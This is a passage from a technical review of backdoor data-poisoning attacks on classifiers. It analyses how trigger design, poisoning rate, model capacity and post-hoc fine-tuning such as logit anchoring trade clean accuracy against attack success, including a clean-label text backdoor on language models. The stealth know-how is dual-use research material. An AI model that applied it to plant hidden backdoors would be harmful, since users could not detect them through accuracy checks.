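If the trigger adds only 8, the altered lorries lie between 18 and 28. A value between 18 and 20 could then belong to a clean or an altered lorry, and the best classifier outputs whichever label is more common in that range in the training set. At a poisoning rate of 5%, clean lorries outnumber altered ones there by 9.5 to 1, so the classifier outputs "lorry" and the trigger fails a fifth of the time. At a rate of 40%, altered lorries outnumber clean ones by 4 to 3, so the classifier outputs "frog" and mislabels a fifth of the clean lorries.

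| Trigger adds | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% or 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 5% | 100% | 80% |
| 8 | 40% | 90% | 100% |
| 3 | 5% | 100% | 30% |
| 3 | 40% | 65% | 100% |

A simple inequality covers all these cases. Let $e$ be the share of clean lorries that the classifier labels "frog". Let $d$ be the distance between clean and triggered lorries, on the scale that Tang and colleagues use for tasks, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Then for every classifier, however large,

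$$\text{ASR}\le d+e$$

because no rule for answering "frog" can apply to triggered lorries more than $d$ more often than to clean ones. When the trigger adds 8, $d$ is 0.8. Each percentage point of ASR above 80% therefore costs at least one point of accuracy on lorries, or half a point of clean accuracy. For a yellow patch that almost never occurs in ordinary photographs, $d$ is close to 1 and the inequality allows a perfect ASR at almost no cost.

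Wang and colleagues work out a general version for two classes and a trigger that always makes the same change to the input. Their definitions imply a formula for the best predictor on poisoned data. Write $f_{\text{clean}}(x)$ for the true probability that a clean input $x$ is outside the target class, $p_{\text{clean}}$ and $p_{\text{trig}}$ for the densities of clean and triggered inputs, and $\rho$ for the poisoning rate. Then

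$$f_{\text{poisoned}}(x)=f_{\text{clean}}(x)\cdot\frac{(1-\rho)\,p_{\text{clean}}(x)}{(1-\rho)\,p_{\text{clean}}(x)+\rho\,p_{\text{trig}}(x)}$$

Where there are no triggered inputs, $p_{\text{trig}}(x)$ is zero, the fraction equals 1, and the two predictors agree exactly. In the example with a trigger of 8 and a poisoning rate of 5%, the probability of "lorry" between 18 and 20 falls from 1 to about 0.9. The label stays the same because the probability is still above 0.5. Wang and colleagues measure errors in the probabilities, so they would count this as damage even though clean accuracy is unchanged.

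A real model only approximates the best predictor. Wang and colleagues call the average gap between a model's probabilities and the best possible ones its risk, and they prove that

$$\text{risk on clean data}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\rho}\,(\text{risk on the poisoned mixture})+\frac{C}{(1-\rho)^{a}}\,h^{a}$$

The constants $C$ and $a$ depend on how the risk penalises errors. The quantity $h$ measures overlap as the chance that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from the centre of its class, measured in the trigger's direction, using the class for which this chance is higher. The proof assumes that clean inputs become rarer with distance from the centre of their class, that the penalty varies smoothly, and that the trigger is long enough compared with how far it moves inputs along the line between the two classes. The attacker can change the data but not the training procedure.

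A proven lower bound shows that some of the clean risk remains, no matter how much data the learner has, if a trigger of fixed length moves some inputs into the middle of the class that the attacker wants the model to misread. The loss is then unavoidable, but it affects the quality of the model's probabilities and may not change many labels.

The distribution of the clean data therefore matters a great deal. If each class forms a Gaussian cloud, clean inputs can occur anywhere, so the overlap never fully disappears. Wang and colleagues show that the attacker should then use a trigger that shifts inputs in the direction in which the data vary least, and that the trigger's length has to grow like $\sqrt{\ln n}$ for $n$ training examples. Going from a thousand examples to a million would lengthen it by about 41%. The trigger has to grow because the clean model improves with more data and the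 attacker has to keep up with it. If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds. Both results assume a fixed poisoning rate and a learner that learns the poisoned mixture about as fast as it would learn clean data.

"Succeeds" has a weak meaning here. The two risks need only be of the same order, so a poisoned model with twice the clean model's risk at every sample size would qualify. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) object in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that even a very large constant factor would satisfy this definition. The theorem rules out a loss of accuracy that persists as data accumulate, but it allows one at any particular sample size.

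In a simulation with 100 training examples, a fifth of them poisoned, Wang and colleagues found that errors on triggered inputs depended heavily on the trigger's direction and were lowest when it ran at right angles to the line between the classes. Clean error varied less, but was higher when the trigger pushed inputs towards the non-target class. Wang and colleagues wrote in their 2023 preprint that a high poisoning rate "will damage" performance on clean data, but changed this to "can damage" in the version published in 2024. The later wording fits the theory better, since a high rate by itself does little harm when the inputs do not overlap.

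### Whether the primary task leaves room

Capacity matters when the model is too simple to represent the best predictor. Suppose the classifier can draw only one boundary on the number line, and the trigger is the one that adds 12. A boundary at 10 separates frogs from lorries perfectly but labels every triggered lorry "lorry". To label any of them "frog", the classifier has to get either all the clean frogs or all the clean lorries wrong. With two boundaries, it can label every clean frog and lorry correctly and every triggered lorry "frog".

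*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines a quantity called memorization capacity. It is the largest number of separate regions of input space, where ordinary data never fall, that the available models can label in every possible combination while still agreeing with the true classifier on ordinary data with probability 1. On the number line, memorization capacity is 0 for classifiers with one boundary and 1 for classifiers with two.

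They prove that a backdoor meeting their conditions exists if this capacity is at least one, and that none exists if it is zero. The capacity here counts only regions into which an allowed trigger can move the inputs. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the ASR the attacker wants and on how flexible the models are. It does not grow with the amount of clean data, so the poisoned share of the training set can shrink toward zero as clean data is added. With a capacity of $k$, the attacker can implant $k$ backdoors at once.

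For a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and checks the sign of the total, spare capacity comes from inputs that carry no information. If the data have $d$ coordinates but lie in a space of only $s$ dimensions, Manoj and Blum show that this capacity is at least $d-s$. A picture of a handwritten digit might have 784 pixels, 100 of which are black in every training image. The classifier can put any weights on those 100 pixels without changing its answer for any ordinary digit. The attacker doesn't need to find them, because a random direction works as a trigger with high probability when $d$ is large enough compared with $s$ and the classes are far enough apart.

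In one of the settings studied, every backdoor reduces clean accuracy. The models are linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, and the data fill a solid convex region, so that every small ball inside it has some chance of containing an example. A two-dimensional case is a disc cut in half by a line through its centre. Turning the line at all moves it across places where ordinary data occur, so every change to the classifier creates errors on clean inputs.

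This is the strongest support for a necessary trade-off, but it depends on how Manoj and Blum define success. They require a model that makes no errors on the clean and poisoned training data together. Zero capacity therefore rules out a backdoor with no loss of clean accuracy, but not one with a small loss, which an attacker might accept. Suppose the data are spread evenly over the disc and the line turns by 3.6 degrees. Two thin wedges, together 2% of the disc, are now on the wrong side. If the trigger moves every input from the other class into the wedge that has switched to the target class, the ASR is 100% and clean accuracy drops by two percentage points. Minimising training errors would produce the turned line rather than the correct one once poisoned examples made up about 2% of the data.

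The other assumptions are also demanding. There must be two classes, each making up at least a fiftieth of the data. At least one of the models the learner can choose from must classify every clean input correctly, and the learner must pick a model with the fewest training errors. The attacker must know the data distribution and the true classifier, and the trigger must not change an input's true class. Manoj and Blum do not calculate the capacity of any deep network. Large networks probably have plenty, since they can fit even random labels, but nobody can calculate how much a particular network has.

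A linear model with an unused direction is the one case where theory delivers exactly equal accuracy. Peinemann and colleagues study a training set with a single poisoned example, which lies entirely in a direction where all the clean data are zero. Split the model's weights into a part $v$ at right angles to that direction and a part $u$ along it. The penalty on large weights splits in the same way, by Pythagoras, and training minimises

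$$\Big[\tfrac12\|v\|^2+C\sum_{\text{clean examples}}\ell(v)\Big]+\Big[\tfrac12\|u\|^2+C\,\ell_{\text{poison}}(u)\Big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on an example and $C$ sets how much the losses count against the penalty. The two brackets have no variable in common. Training therefore finds the same $v$ as it would without the poisoned example, and $u$ has no effect on clean inputs. The proof covers linear classification and linear regression, and it assumes that training reaches the optimum. Peinemann and colleagues checked it by adding a coordinate that was zero for every clean example. On 100 test inputs, the predictions of the clean and poisoned models were identical to two decimal places.

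### One poisoned example, and a limited number of clean ones

Wang and colleagues left open whether an attack could succeed as the poisoning rate shrinks towards zero. Peinemann and colleagues show that one poisoned example is enough under certain conditions, even when the attacker has not seen the training data. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost every other direction, so clean examples have little influence on the model's weights in that direction. A poisoned example with a large enough magnitude in that direction outweighs them all. The attacker later triggers the backdoor by adding a multiple of the same example to an input.

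For linear models, the attacker needs to know the size of the training set, a limit on how far clean inputs lie from zero, the range of the model's outputs, the learning algorithm and the strength of its penalty on large weights. For regression, where the attacker wants a specific number as the output, the proof also requires that the attacker can query the trained model.

The result for neural networks requires more conditions. The network must use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, and must omit the constant terms that most networks add in each layer. Its layers must be very wide and start from random Gaussian weights. Training must minimise squared error in infinitesimally small steps and move the weights only a limited distance. The attacker must also know how sharply the trained network's output can change near the poisoned example. Under these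 conditions, the network learns the attacker's label for that example with high probability, and a strong enough trigger then forces the same label on any input.

These theorems are about attack success. Outside the case of an unused direction, the guarantee for clean data is much weaker:

$$\text{risk on clean data}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-1/n}\,(\text{risk on the poisoned mixture})$$

Both sides of the inequality refer to the poisoned model, so it doesn't compare that model with a clean one. It holds because nearly all of the mixture is clean data. With 1,000 training examples the factor is 1.001, but that doesn't prove that the backdoor barely reduces accuracy. If the single poisoned example had badly distorted the weights, both sides would be large.

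The bound also assumes that the learner draws all $n$ examples at random from the mixture. About 37% of such training sets would contain no poisoned example, whereas the attack theorems assume that one is always there. Peinemann and colleagues point out this difference and note that with a few poisoned examples instead of one, a training set would be unlikely to contain none.

In their experiments on seven datasets, one poisoned example gave perfect attack success in classification. They report no significant increase in error on the primary task, though accuracy showed a "modest drop" in some cases. For CIFAR-10, where the model separated vehicles from animals, the trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean image, with both treated as vectors. Such a trigger avoids overlap with clean images through its size alone, and an image that carries it would probably not pass for a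 normal photograph.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) describes another way the amount of clean data affects accuracy. In its setup, the attacker chooses how strong the trigger is in training, but the trigger's strength is fixed when the model is in use, since a sticker on a real stop sign can only be so large. In the paper's theory, clean accuracy rises as the training trigger gets stronger, while the ASR rises to a peak and then falls.

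They model the data as two equally common Gaussian clouds with the same spread and opposite centres, $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The attacker alters less than half of the training set, taking all the altered examples from one class. The learner fits a linear model with a convex loss and a penalty on large weights. The number of features $p$ and the number of examples $n$ grow together in a fixed ratio, and the trigger's direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes. For a model with weights $\theta$,

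$$\text{clean accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^{\top}\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^{\top}\Sigma\,\theta}}\right)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the data and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator measures how well the weights line up with the true difference between the classes, and the denominator how widely the model's scores vary.

At zero strength the trigger is invisible, so the poisoned examples are simply mislabelled and each one cancels a correct example. In the formula that Flynn and colleagues derive for squared loss, the alignment $\theta^{\top}\mu$ is then proportional to $1-2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the poisoning rate. As the trigger gets stronger, the model can distinguish the poisoned examples from clean lorries, and they stop interfering. In the limit, the only effect of the poisoning is to remove a share $\rho$ of the learner's clean data.

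Better alignment raises accuracy only when data are limited. With far more examples than features, the denominator grows in proportion to the numerator and the improvement cancels out. With fewer examples, random error in the weights adds an amount to the denominator that grows with $p/n$. For two CIFAR-10 classes with a $p/n$ of about 0.32, Flynn and colleagues calculate that this error makes up 19.7% of the variance under the square root. With those figures, a 5% improvement in alignment would raise the whole ratio by only about 0.9% if the error stayed the same, so the gain in clean accuracy may be small.

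The ASR eventually falls because a very strong training trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that the model learns only a small weight in the trigger's direction. The weaker fixed trigger used after training then has little effect. Strengthening the training trigger therefore improves both clean accuracy and the ASR until the ASR peaks, and only after that does the attacker have to choose between them.

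Flynn and colleagues prove more for squared loss than for other convex losses. For squared loss, they show that alignment with the true classes rises and that the weight on the trigger has a single peak, up to errors that vanish as the data grow. For other convex losses, including the logistic loss, they prove that the weight on the trigger is greatest at some finite strength, but the increase in clean accuracy has weaker support. With unlimited data, the poisoned model approaches one unaffected by the poisoned examples as the trigger grows, but the argument for a steady rise covers only a single training step. The step from alignment to accuracy is also approximate. Experiments with logistic regression and with ResNet-18, a deep network that the theory does not cover, showed the same pattern on two CIFAR-10 classes.

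Wang and colleagues found no such peak because they strengthened the trigger in training and in use together. When they raised the brightness of a patch on CIFAR-10 images from 15 to 30 out of 255, a residual network's clean accuracy rose from 90% to 93% and its accuracy on triggered images rose from 87% to 99%.

### An ImageNet model with no measurable loss

The backdoor attack by Schneider and colleagues is a good candidate for a counterexample to the claim that every backdoor lowers clean accuracy, because it puts heavy demands on the network by using a different trigger for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A clean ResNet-18 that they trained for comparison reached 68.49% accuracy, and they report that the backdoored models had the same clean accuracy in all runs. With a patch as the trigger, increasing the number of poisoned images from 2,000 to 8,000 raised the ASR from 80.1% to 95.7%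 without visibly lowering clean accuracy.

ResNet-18 is a small network for ImageNet, and deeper ResNets classify ImageNet images more accurately, so the primary task could have used more capacity than the network had. By the simple capacity argument, a backdoor with 1,000 targets should therefore have reduced clean accuracy. Either the backdoor needed very little capacity, or it used capacity that did not help to recognise ordinary images.

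The comparison cannot rule out a very small loss. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so an accuracy near 68.5% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, and Schneider and colleagues mention only one clean model. The poisoned images also made up at most 0.62% of the training set, so nearly all the clean data remained. A drop of 0.1 percentage points in clean accuracy would be hard to detect, but a user who relies on a validation score could not detect it either.

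### What remains of the trade-off

Overlap is the only one of these causes that limits every attacker. If triggered inputs coincide with clean inputs from other classes, no attacker can achieve both perfect ASR and perfect clean accuracy, however large the network or training set. Attackers can mostly avoid overlap by choosing a trigger that ordinary data do not contain, but they have less freedom to do this if the trigger must be a natural feature or a subtle change to the whole image.

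Limited model capacity and limited data can further reduce clean accuracy, by an amount that depends on the model and the task. More parameters help only if the learner encodes the backdoor in parameters that the primary task does not need. Replacing clean examples with poisoned ones also takes information away from the learner, while adding poisoned examples to an intact dataset does not.

The attacker's access determines how much of the avoidable loss occurs. Qi and colleagues' attacker heavily damaged compact networks, which could not adjust afterwards. Schneider and colleagues' attacker did not alter the model directly, but the victim's own training fitted the backdoor around the primary task.

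So even with a small network and a difficult task, someone checking a model cannot rely on a drop in clean accuracy to reveal a backdoor. Manoj and Blum describe a different warning sign for people who have the training data. If a clear gap separates the classes and the trigger is too short to cross it, a linear learner required to keep the full gap cannot perfectly fit a sufficiently poisoned training set, although it could have fitted the clean one.

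## How much attack success a given loss of accuracy buys

In the running example, the attack lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points and achieved an ASR of 90%. Altering fewer training images might have lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. Whether the ASR would then have been 80% or 20% determines how strong a backdoor can be before a user notices the drop in accuracy.

One attack yields many such pairs because the attacker can choose how much each goal counts. In short form, the weighted sum that the attacker minimises is

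$$L_{\text{trig}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{trig}}$ and $L_{\text{clean}}$ are the average losses on triggered and clean inputs. A higher $\lambda$ favours clean accuracy over attack success. A data supplier sets $\lambda$ indirectly, through the poisoning rate $\rho$. Ordinary training on the poisoned mixture minimises $\rho L_{\text{trig}}+(1-\rho)L_{\text{clean}}$, and dividing by $\rho$ gives the formula above with

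$$\lambda=\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

A poisoning rate of 5% therefore corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 19, and a rate of 20% to a $\lambda$ of 4. The match is imperfect because, in a training set of 50,000 images, a rate of 1% means only 500 images carry the trigger, while a trainer who sets $\lambda$ to 99 can still use the trigger on every image.

$\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between clean loss and triggered loss. With a $\lambda$ of 19, the attacker accepts an extra unit of clean loss only if it removes at least 19 units of triggered loss. With a $\lambda$ of 4, removing 4 units is enough. For any attack, the best pairs of losses across all values of $\lambda$ therefore form a curve with diminishing returns. This holds exactly only for losses, and only if training finds the true minimum. ASR and clean accuracy are based on counts of answers, so the trade-off curve between them can have a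 different shape. If the network can meet both goals completely, as it can when triggered and clean inputs don't overlap and it has capacity to spare, every positive $\lambda$ leads to the same pair of losses and there is no trade-off.

### Leverage and the area under the curve

In the 2022 revision of *TrojanZoo*, Pang and colleagues argue that a single ASR and a single accuracy drop cannot describe how well an attack trades one for the other. For each attack on CIFAR-10, they varied the share of triggered inputs in the training data, using a 3×3 patch that was 80% transparent, and capped the clean accuracy drop at three points. They then rescaled each attack's ASR and accuracy drop to run from 0 to 1, and computed the area under the curve of accuracy drop plotted against ASR. The area is small if ASR rises before the model's accuracy falls, and 0.5 if the accuracy drop grows in proportion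 to ASR, which makes the curve a straight line.

The curves of all the attacks bent strongly, so a small loss of accuracy could bring a large rise in ASR. Pang and colleagues call this "leverage". IMC, an attack that adjusts the trigger and the model together, had the smallest area. They suggest that this joint adjustment lets the attacker reach the highest ASR at any given accuracy.

The averages come from ten backdoored models per setting, with 100 pairs of clean and triggered inputs for each model. If the accuracy figures also come from those 1,000 clean inputs, an accuracy near 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, which is large for a curve that spans at most three points.

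*TrojanZoo* takes the term "leverage" from *A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) but uses it differently. In the earlier paper, the attacker must make a model misclassify particular inputs with a fixed confidence, and can change the inputs, the model or both. Leverage there is the finding that a slightly larger change to the input greatly reduces the damage to the model's other answers. *TrojanZoo* uses the term for getting more attack success in return for a small sacrifice, which *A Tale of Evil Twins* calls "amplification".

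The earlier paper also rescaled its measurements, which can make a small effect look large. In its road-sign result, changing the input by 5% of the amount that would have been enough on its own reduced the damage to other answers by more than 48% of its maximum. But that maximum was an accuracy drop of only 0.27 points, so the reduction was about 0.13 points.

### What rescaling throws away

Rescaling each attack to its own range lets one compare the shapes of the curves but removes their levels. These invented figures describe two attacks on the same classifier:

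| Clean accuracy drop (points) | ASR of attack A (invented) | ASR of attack B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 60% |
| 1 | 18% | 70% |
| 2 | 19.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 20% | 90% |

Attack A makes 80% of its total ASR gain from the first point of accuracy lost, so its rescaled curve bends sharply and has an area of 0.25. Attack B gains ten points of ASR for every point of accuracy lost, so its curve is straight and has an area of 0.50. B has a far higher ASR at every accuracy and gains more ASR from each point lost, including the first, but A is the better attack by this measure because its area is smaller.

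The attacks in *TrojanZoo* do differ this much in level. With the same faint patch on CIFAR-10, their ASRs ranged from 10.3%, about what guessing among ten classes would give, to 100%. BadNets reached 72.4% and IMC reached 100%. IMC was therefore strong in level as well as in shape, but a reader could not have learned that from the areas alone. Averaging the ASR over a fixed range of accuracy drops would preserve the differences in level. In the invented example, that average is 17.5% for A and 75% for B.

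### FLIP

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, published a trade-off curve with all its numbers. Their attack, FLIP, changes only the training labels, not the images. They first train a network with a conventional backdoor, then search for labels that make training on clean images follow the same training trajectory. They write the attacker's goal as maximising attack success rate plus $\lambda$ times clean accuracy. Solving this directly would require differentiating through the victim's entire training run, so they trace the curve by varying how many labels they change.

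The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. ASR here is the share of truck images containing the trigger that the network labels "deer". The wave trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, the corner trigger is a black-and-white patch in each corner, and the pixel trigger alters three pixels.

| Labels changed (of 50,000) | Wave: accuracy / ASR | Corners: accuracy / ASR | Pixels: accuracy / ASR |
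|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.38 / 0.1 | 92.52 / 0.0 | 92.57 / 0.0 |
| 150 | 92.26 / 12.4 | 92.37 / 28.4 | 92.24 / 3.3 |
| 300 | 92.09 / 54.9 | 92.03 / 95.3 | 91.67 / 6.0 |
| 500 | 91.73 / 87.2 | 91.59 / 99.6 | 91.24 / 10.8 |
| 1,000 | 90.68 / 99.4 | 90.80 / 99.5 | 90.00 / 21.2 |
| 1,500 | 89.87 / 99.8 | 89.91 / 99.9 | 88.92 / 29.9 |

The wave trigger's trade-off curve is steepest between 150 and 300 labels, where ASR rises by 42.5 points and accuracy falls by 0.17 points. The last 500 labels lower accuracy by 0.81 points and raise ASR by only 0.4. The corner trigger's curve is also steepest between 150 and 300 labels, where ASR rises by 66.9 points and accuracy falls by 0.34.

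With the pixel trigger, by contrast, ASR rises almost linearly, by about eight points for each point of accuracy lost. The picture-wide filter that Qi and colleagues tested had a similar rate, about ten points.

The table also suggests why attack success can rise sharply for a small loss of accuracy. Wrong labels damage the primary task by themselves, and here each further hundred lowers accuracy by roughly 0.2 points, whichever trigger is used. For the wave and corner triggers, ASR jumps once the network has trained on a few hundred useful labels, then levels off near its maximum. Plotted against lost accuracy, it therefore climbs steeply and then flattens. The pixel trigger is hard to implant through labels alone, so its ASR rises as gradually as accuracy falls.

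Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack with 1,500 changed labels. With the wave trigger, accuracy was 89.47% and ASR was 99.73%, both close to the original figures. With a patch in one corner instead of the original four, accuracy was almost the same, at 89.94%, but ASR was 32.4% instead of 99.9%. The lower ASR doesn't contradict the original result, because the triggers differ. The comparison fits the idea that the accuracy loss comes from the number of wrong labels and not from how well the backdoor works, but it rests on a single run.

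The ratio on the steepest stretch, 250 points of ASR gained per point of accuracy lost, is much less certain than the rise in ASR. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.35 points across Dey and Islam's three runs with the wave trigger. If the original runs varied as much, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 0.16 points, almost as large as the measured drop of 0.17.

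The same variation limits what a user can learn from an accuracy test. A user who tolerates a 0.7-point drop in accuracy would accept the network with 500 changed labels and an ASR of 87.2%. To keep the corner trigger's ASR below 30%, the user would have to reject any network more than about 0.15 points below the baseline, which is 15 test images in 10,000. Clean networks trained from different starting points often differ by more than that.

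Applying the area measure from *TrojanZoo* to these figures gives about 0.16 for the wave, 0.10 for the corners and 0.51 for the pixels (leaving out the last pixel result, which exceeds the three-point cap). That ranking is sensible, but the wave's area would have been 0.44 if the experiment had stopped at 500 labels. Changing another thousand labels lowers accuracy by 1.86 points and raises ASR by only 12.6 points, yet the score improves from 0.44 to 0.16 because the flat end of the curve makes the early part look steeper. A common cap prevents this only if every attack's curve reaches it.

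Jha and colleagues' results show the same weakness as the invented example. For the wave trigger on a different network, VGG-19, the area is 0.53, slightly worse than the 0.51 for the pixel trigger on ResNet-32. But at an accuracy drop of about 2.6 points, the wave trigger's ASR was 69.5% and the pixel trigger's was only 21.2%. A straight-line estimate between the measured points also gives the wave trigger a higher ASR at every drop.

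### PatchBackdoor

In *PatchBackdoor* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2023), the attacker varies a loss weight directly and never touches the model. The attacker fixes a printed patch where a camera will always see it, for example on a wall. The patch should leave the model's answers unchanged until a second object, the trigger, comes into view. The attacker adjusts the pixels of the patch $p$ to minimise

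$$\alpha L_{\text{clean}}(p)+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{attack}}(p)$$

where $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss on images that contain the trigger. This is the earlier objective with $\lambda=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. At one end of the curve, $\alpha$ is 0 and the result is an ordinary adversarial patch, which causes errors with or without a trigger. At the other end, $\alpha$ is 1 and the patch only tries to preserve the model's answers. Yuan and colleagues found a weight of 0.5, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 1, to be a good choice in most cases.

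They plotted clean accuracy against ASR for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 in several set-ups. In each one, changing the weight $\alpha$ moves the attacker along a curve on which raising either measure lowers the other. They discuss where the curves lie but not how sharply they bend. Using a smaller patch shifted the whole curve, lowering both accuracy and ASR. Moving the trigger further from the patch also shifted the curve for the worse, and using a change in brightness as the trigger did so slightly.

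On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, a bigger trigger raised accuracy on images without a trigger. Yuan and colleagues explain that a bigger trigger makes the attack easier, so more of the patch can go towards preserving that accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 94.26% to 84.01% with the patch in view, at an ASR of 95.53%. When Yuan and colleagues instead poisoned 10% of the training data for the same type of network, they got 90.99% accuracy and an ASR of 95.39%. Some of the accuracy lost with the patch is probably due to shrinking each 32×32 image to about 25×25 to make room for it, rather than to the backdoor. If so, even an $\alpha$ of 1 would not bring accuracy back to the baseline. On Imagenette, a VGG-16 kept its accuracy (95.92% before, 95.95% after) at an ASR of 96.82%. Yuan and colleagues count every misclassified image with a trigger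 as a success, so ordinary mistakes raise their ASRs a little.

A user who tests this model before installing it will measure exactly the baseline accuracy, since nobody has altered the model. Accuracy drops only once the patch is in the camera's view, so the user would have to monitor accuracy at the site to detect the loss.

An attack that has not finished training can fall short of the Pareto front, where neither accuracy nor attack success rate (ASR) can improve without lowering the other. After five minutes of training on Imagenette, a patch gave 92.69% accuracy and an ASR of 94.04%. After about eleven minutes, both had improved, to 95.15% and 94.31%. A curve drawn from half-trained attacks would therefore overstate how much accuracy is lost to reach a given ASR.

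### Curves published since 2025

*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) plots ASR against the drop in clean accuracy for several attacks that change only labels. Averaged over six image datasets, attacks such as FLIP often lost more than eight points of accuracy to get an ASR above 50%, whereas Jha and colleagues lost 0.29 points to get an ASR of 54.9% with the wave trigger. But Xu and colleagues attacked images from every class instead of only trucks, used another network by default, and included datasets on which FLIP failed. Even on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they report losses above five points for the earlier attacks. FLIP's ability to reach a high ASR with little loss of accuracy therefore depends on the network, trigger and classes.

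Xu and colleagues' own attack, GCB, trains a generative network to find a variation that already occurs within the classes, such as background colour, and that another network can easily recognise. The attacker then relabels the images in which this variation is strongest. On CIFAR-100, the ASR again rose steeply, from 45.9% with 0.1% of the images outside the target class relabelled to 92.1% with 0.5% and 96.7% with 1%. They report an ASR above 90% on this dataset with a loss of less than half a percentage point of accuracy.

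By contrast, a version that used darkness as the trigger had ASRs of 2.9%, 11.4% and 42.9% on CIFAR-10 at the same three poisoning rates. As with FLIP's pixel trigger, a pattern that is hard for the network to learn achieves little attack success at low poisoning rates.

Despite the paper's title, GCB doesn't break the trade-off. It shifts the curve to much smaller losses of accuracy, but on CIFAR-100 the attacker still has to relabel more images to get a higher ASR. In tests on photographs with several labels each, GCB didn't dominate the older attack it was compared with. On one dataset, the older attack had an ASR of 87.5% and a mean average precision (a measure of accuracy for such tasks) of 91.8, against 67.5% and 93.9 for GCB. Without the rest of both curves, we can't tell which attack would have the higher ASR at equal accuracy. The older attack did much more damage to the class it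 targeted, where its precision was 74.8 and GCB's was 93.5, so a user who checked each class separately would have been more likely to notice it.

For language models, *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports curves with no visible loss of clean accuracy, which stayed near 90% on all three datasets as the poisoning rate rose from 0.5% to 10%. The attacker rewrites some training texts in a particular style but keeps their correct labels. Over the same range, the attack success rate on a hate-speech dataset climbed from 0% to about 60%, with smaller gains once the poisoning rate passed 5%. On IMDB film reviews, it was already close to 100% at a poisoning rate of 1% or 2%.

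Here the attacker would stop adding poisoned texts mainly because someone might read them. Rescaling these curves would be a mistake because it would stretch chance differences in accuracy between training runs to fill the whole range from 0 to 1, and the area under the curve would mostly measure noise.

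## How benign or retained data restores clean accuracy

A data supplier can trade clean accuracy against attack success by poisoning more or fewer examples. An attacker who has the model's weights can also try to improve the trade-off itself, by training on inputs without the trigger so that the model keeps treating them as it did before. Attack papers usually call this step fine-tuning and say that it restores or preserves accuracy.

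### The repair as an objective

The attacker's objective now takes a more general form:

$$L_{\text{trig}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D\big(f_\theta(x),\,q(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a benign input, $q(x)$ is the output the attacker wants for it, and $D$ measures how far the model's output is from $q(x)$. If $q(x)$ is the correct label, the right-hand term is the clean loss from the earlier objective. The attacker can also set $q(x)$ to the original model's output for $x$, even when that output is wrong.

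The attacker can implant the backdoor first and restore clean accuracy afterwards, or train for both at once. To see why the results differ, suppose training can change two weights. A change of $a$ in the first raises the "frog" score of every image by $a$, and a change of $b$ in the second raises it by $b$ only for images with the patch. The attacker wants the score to stay the same on clean images and rise by 1 on patched ones, so the penalties are $\tfrac12a^2$ for clean images and $\tfrac12(a+b-1)^2$ for patched ones.

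| Training | $a$ | $b$ | Rise on clean images | Rise on patched images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched images only | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Patched images, then clean images | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Both at once | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training on patched images increases the weights $a$ and $b$ equally, since both raise the score by the same amount. Later training on clean images returns $a$ to zero but leaves $b$ unchanged, so it restores clean accuracy and removes half of the backdoor's effect. When both penalties are active, $b$ grows to make up for $a$'s lost contribution to the score.

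Without the second weight, the two goals would conflict. Joint training would give the compromise $a=1/(1+\lambda)$, and a complete repair afterwards would erase the backdoor. Real networks fall somewhere between these cases, and an attacker who repairs afterwards can stop early, so how much of a backdoor survives has to be measured experimentally.

The benign signal can come from three places:

| Benign signal | What the attacker needs | Errors it can correct | Errors it leaves |
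|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled clean data | Inputs with correct labels | Any error on inputs like those in the sample, including the original model's own | Errors on kinds of input that the sample lacks |
| A clean model's outputs | Inputs and a copy of a clean model | Departures from that model's answers | That model's own mistakes |
| Retained intermediate data | Recorded activations and the honest version of the layers that received them | Changes in what those layers output | The honest model's mistakes, and damage to any other layers |

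A label contains less information than a model's output. For a photograph of a lorry, the label is just "lorry", while a clean model's output also gives "aeroplane" a higher score than "frog". This difference should matter most when the attacker has few images. A network that already classifies all of them correctly and confidently has almost no label loss left to reduce, even if it is getting worse on other images.

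### Logit anchoring

The plain attack that Zhang and colleagues ran on finished networks lowered accuracy even though it included labelled clean data. Their remedy, logit anchoring, adds a penalty on changes in the network's class scores (logits) for clean inputs:

$$L_{\text{anchor}}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_i\big(s_i(\theta+\delta,x)-s_i(\theta,x)\big)^2\Big]$$

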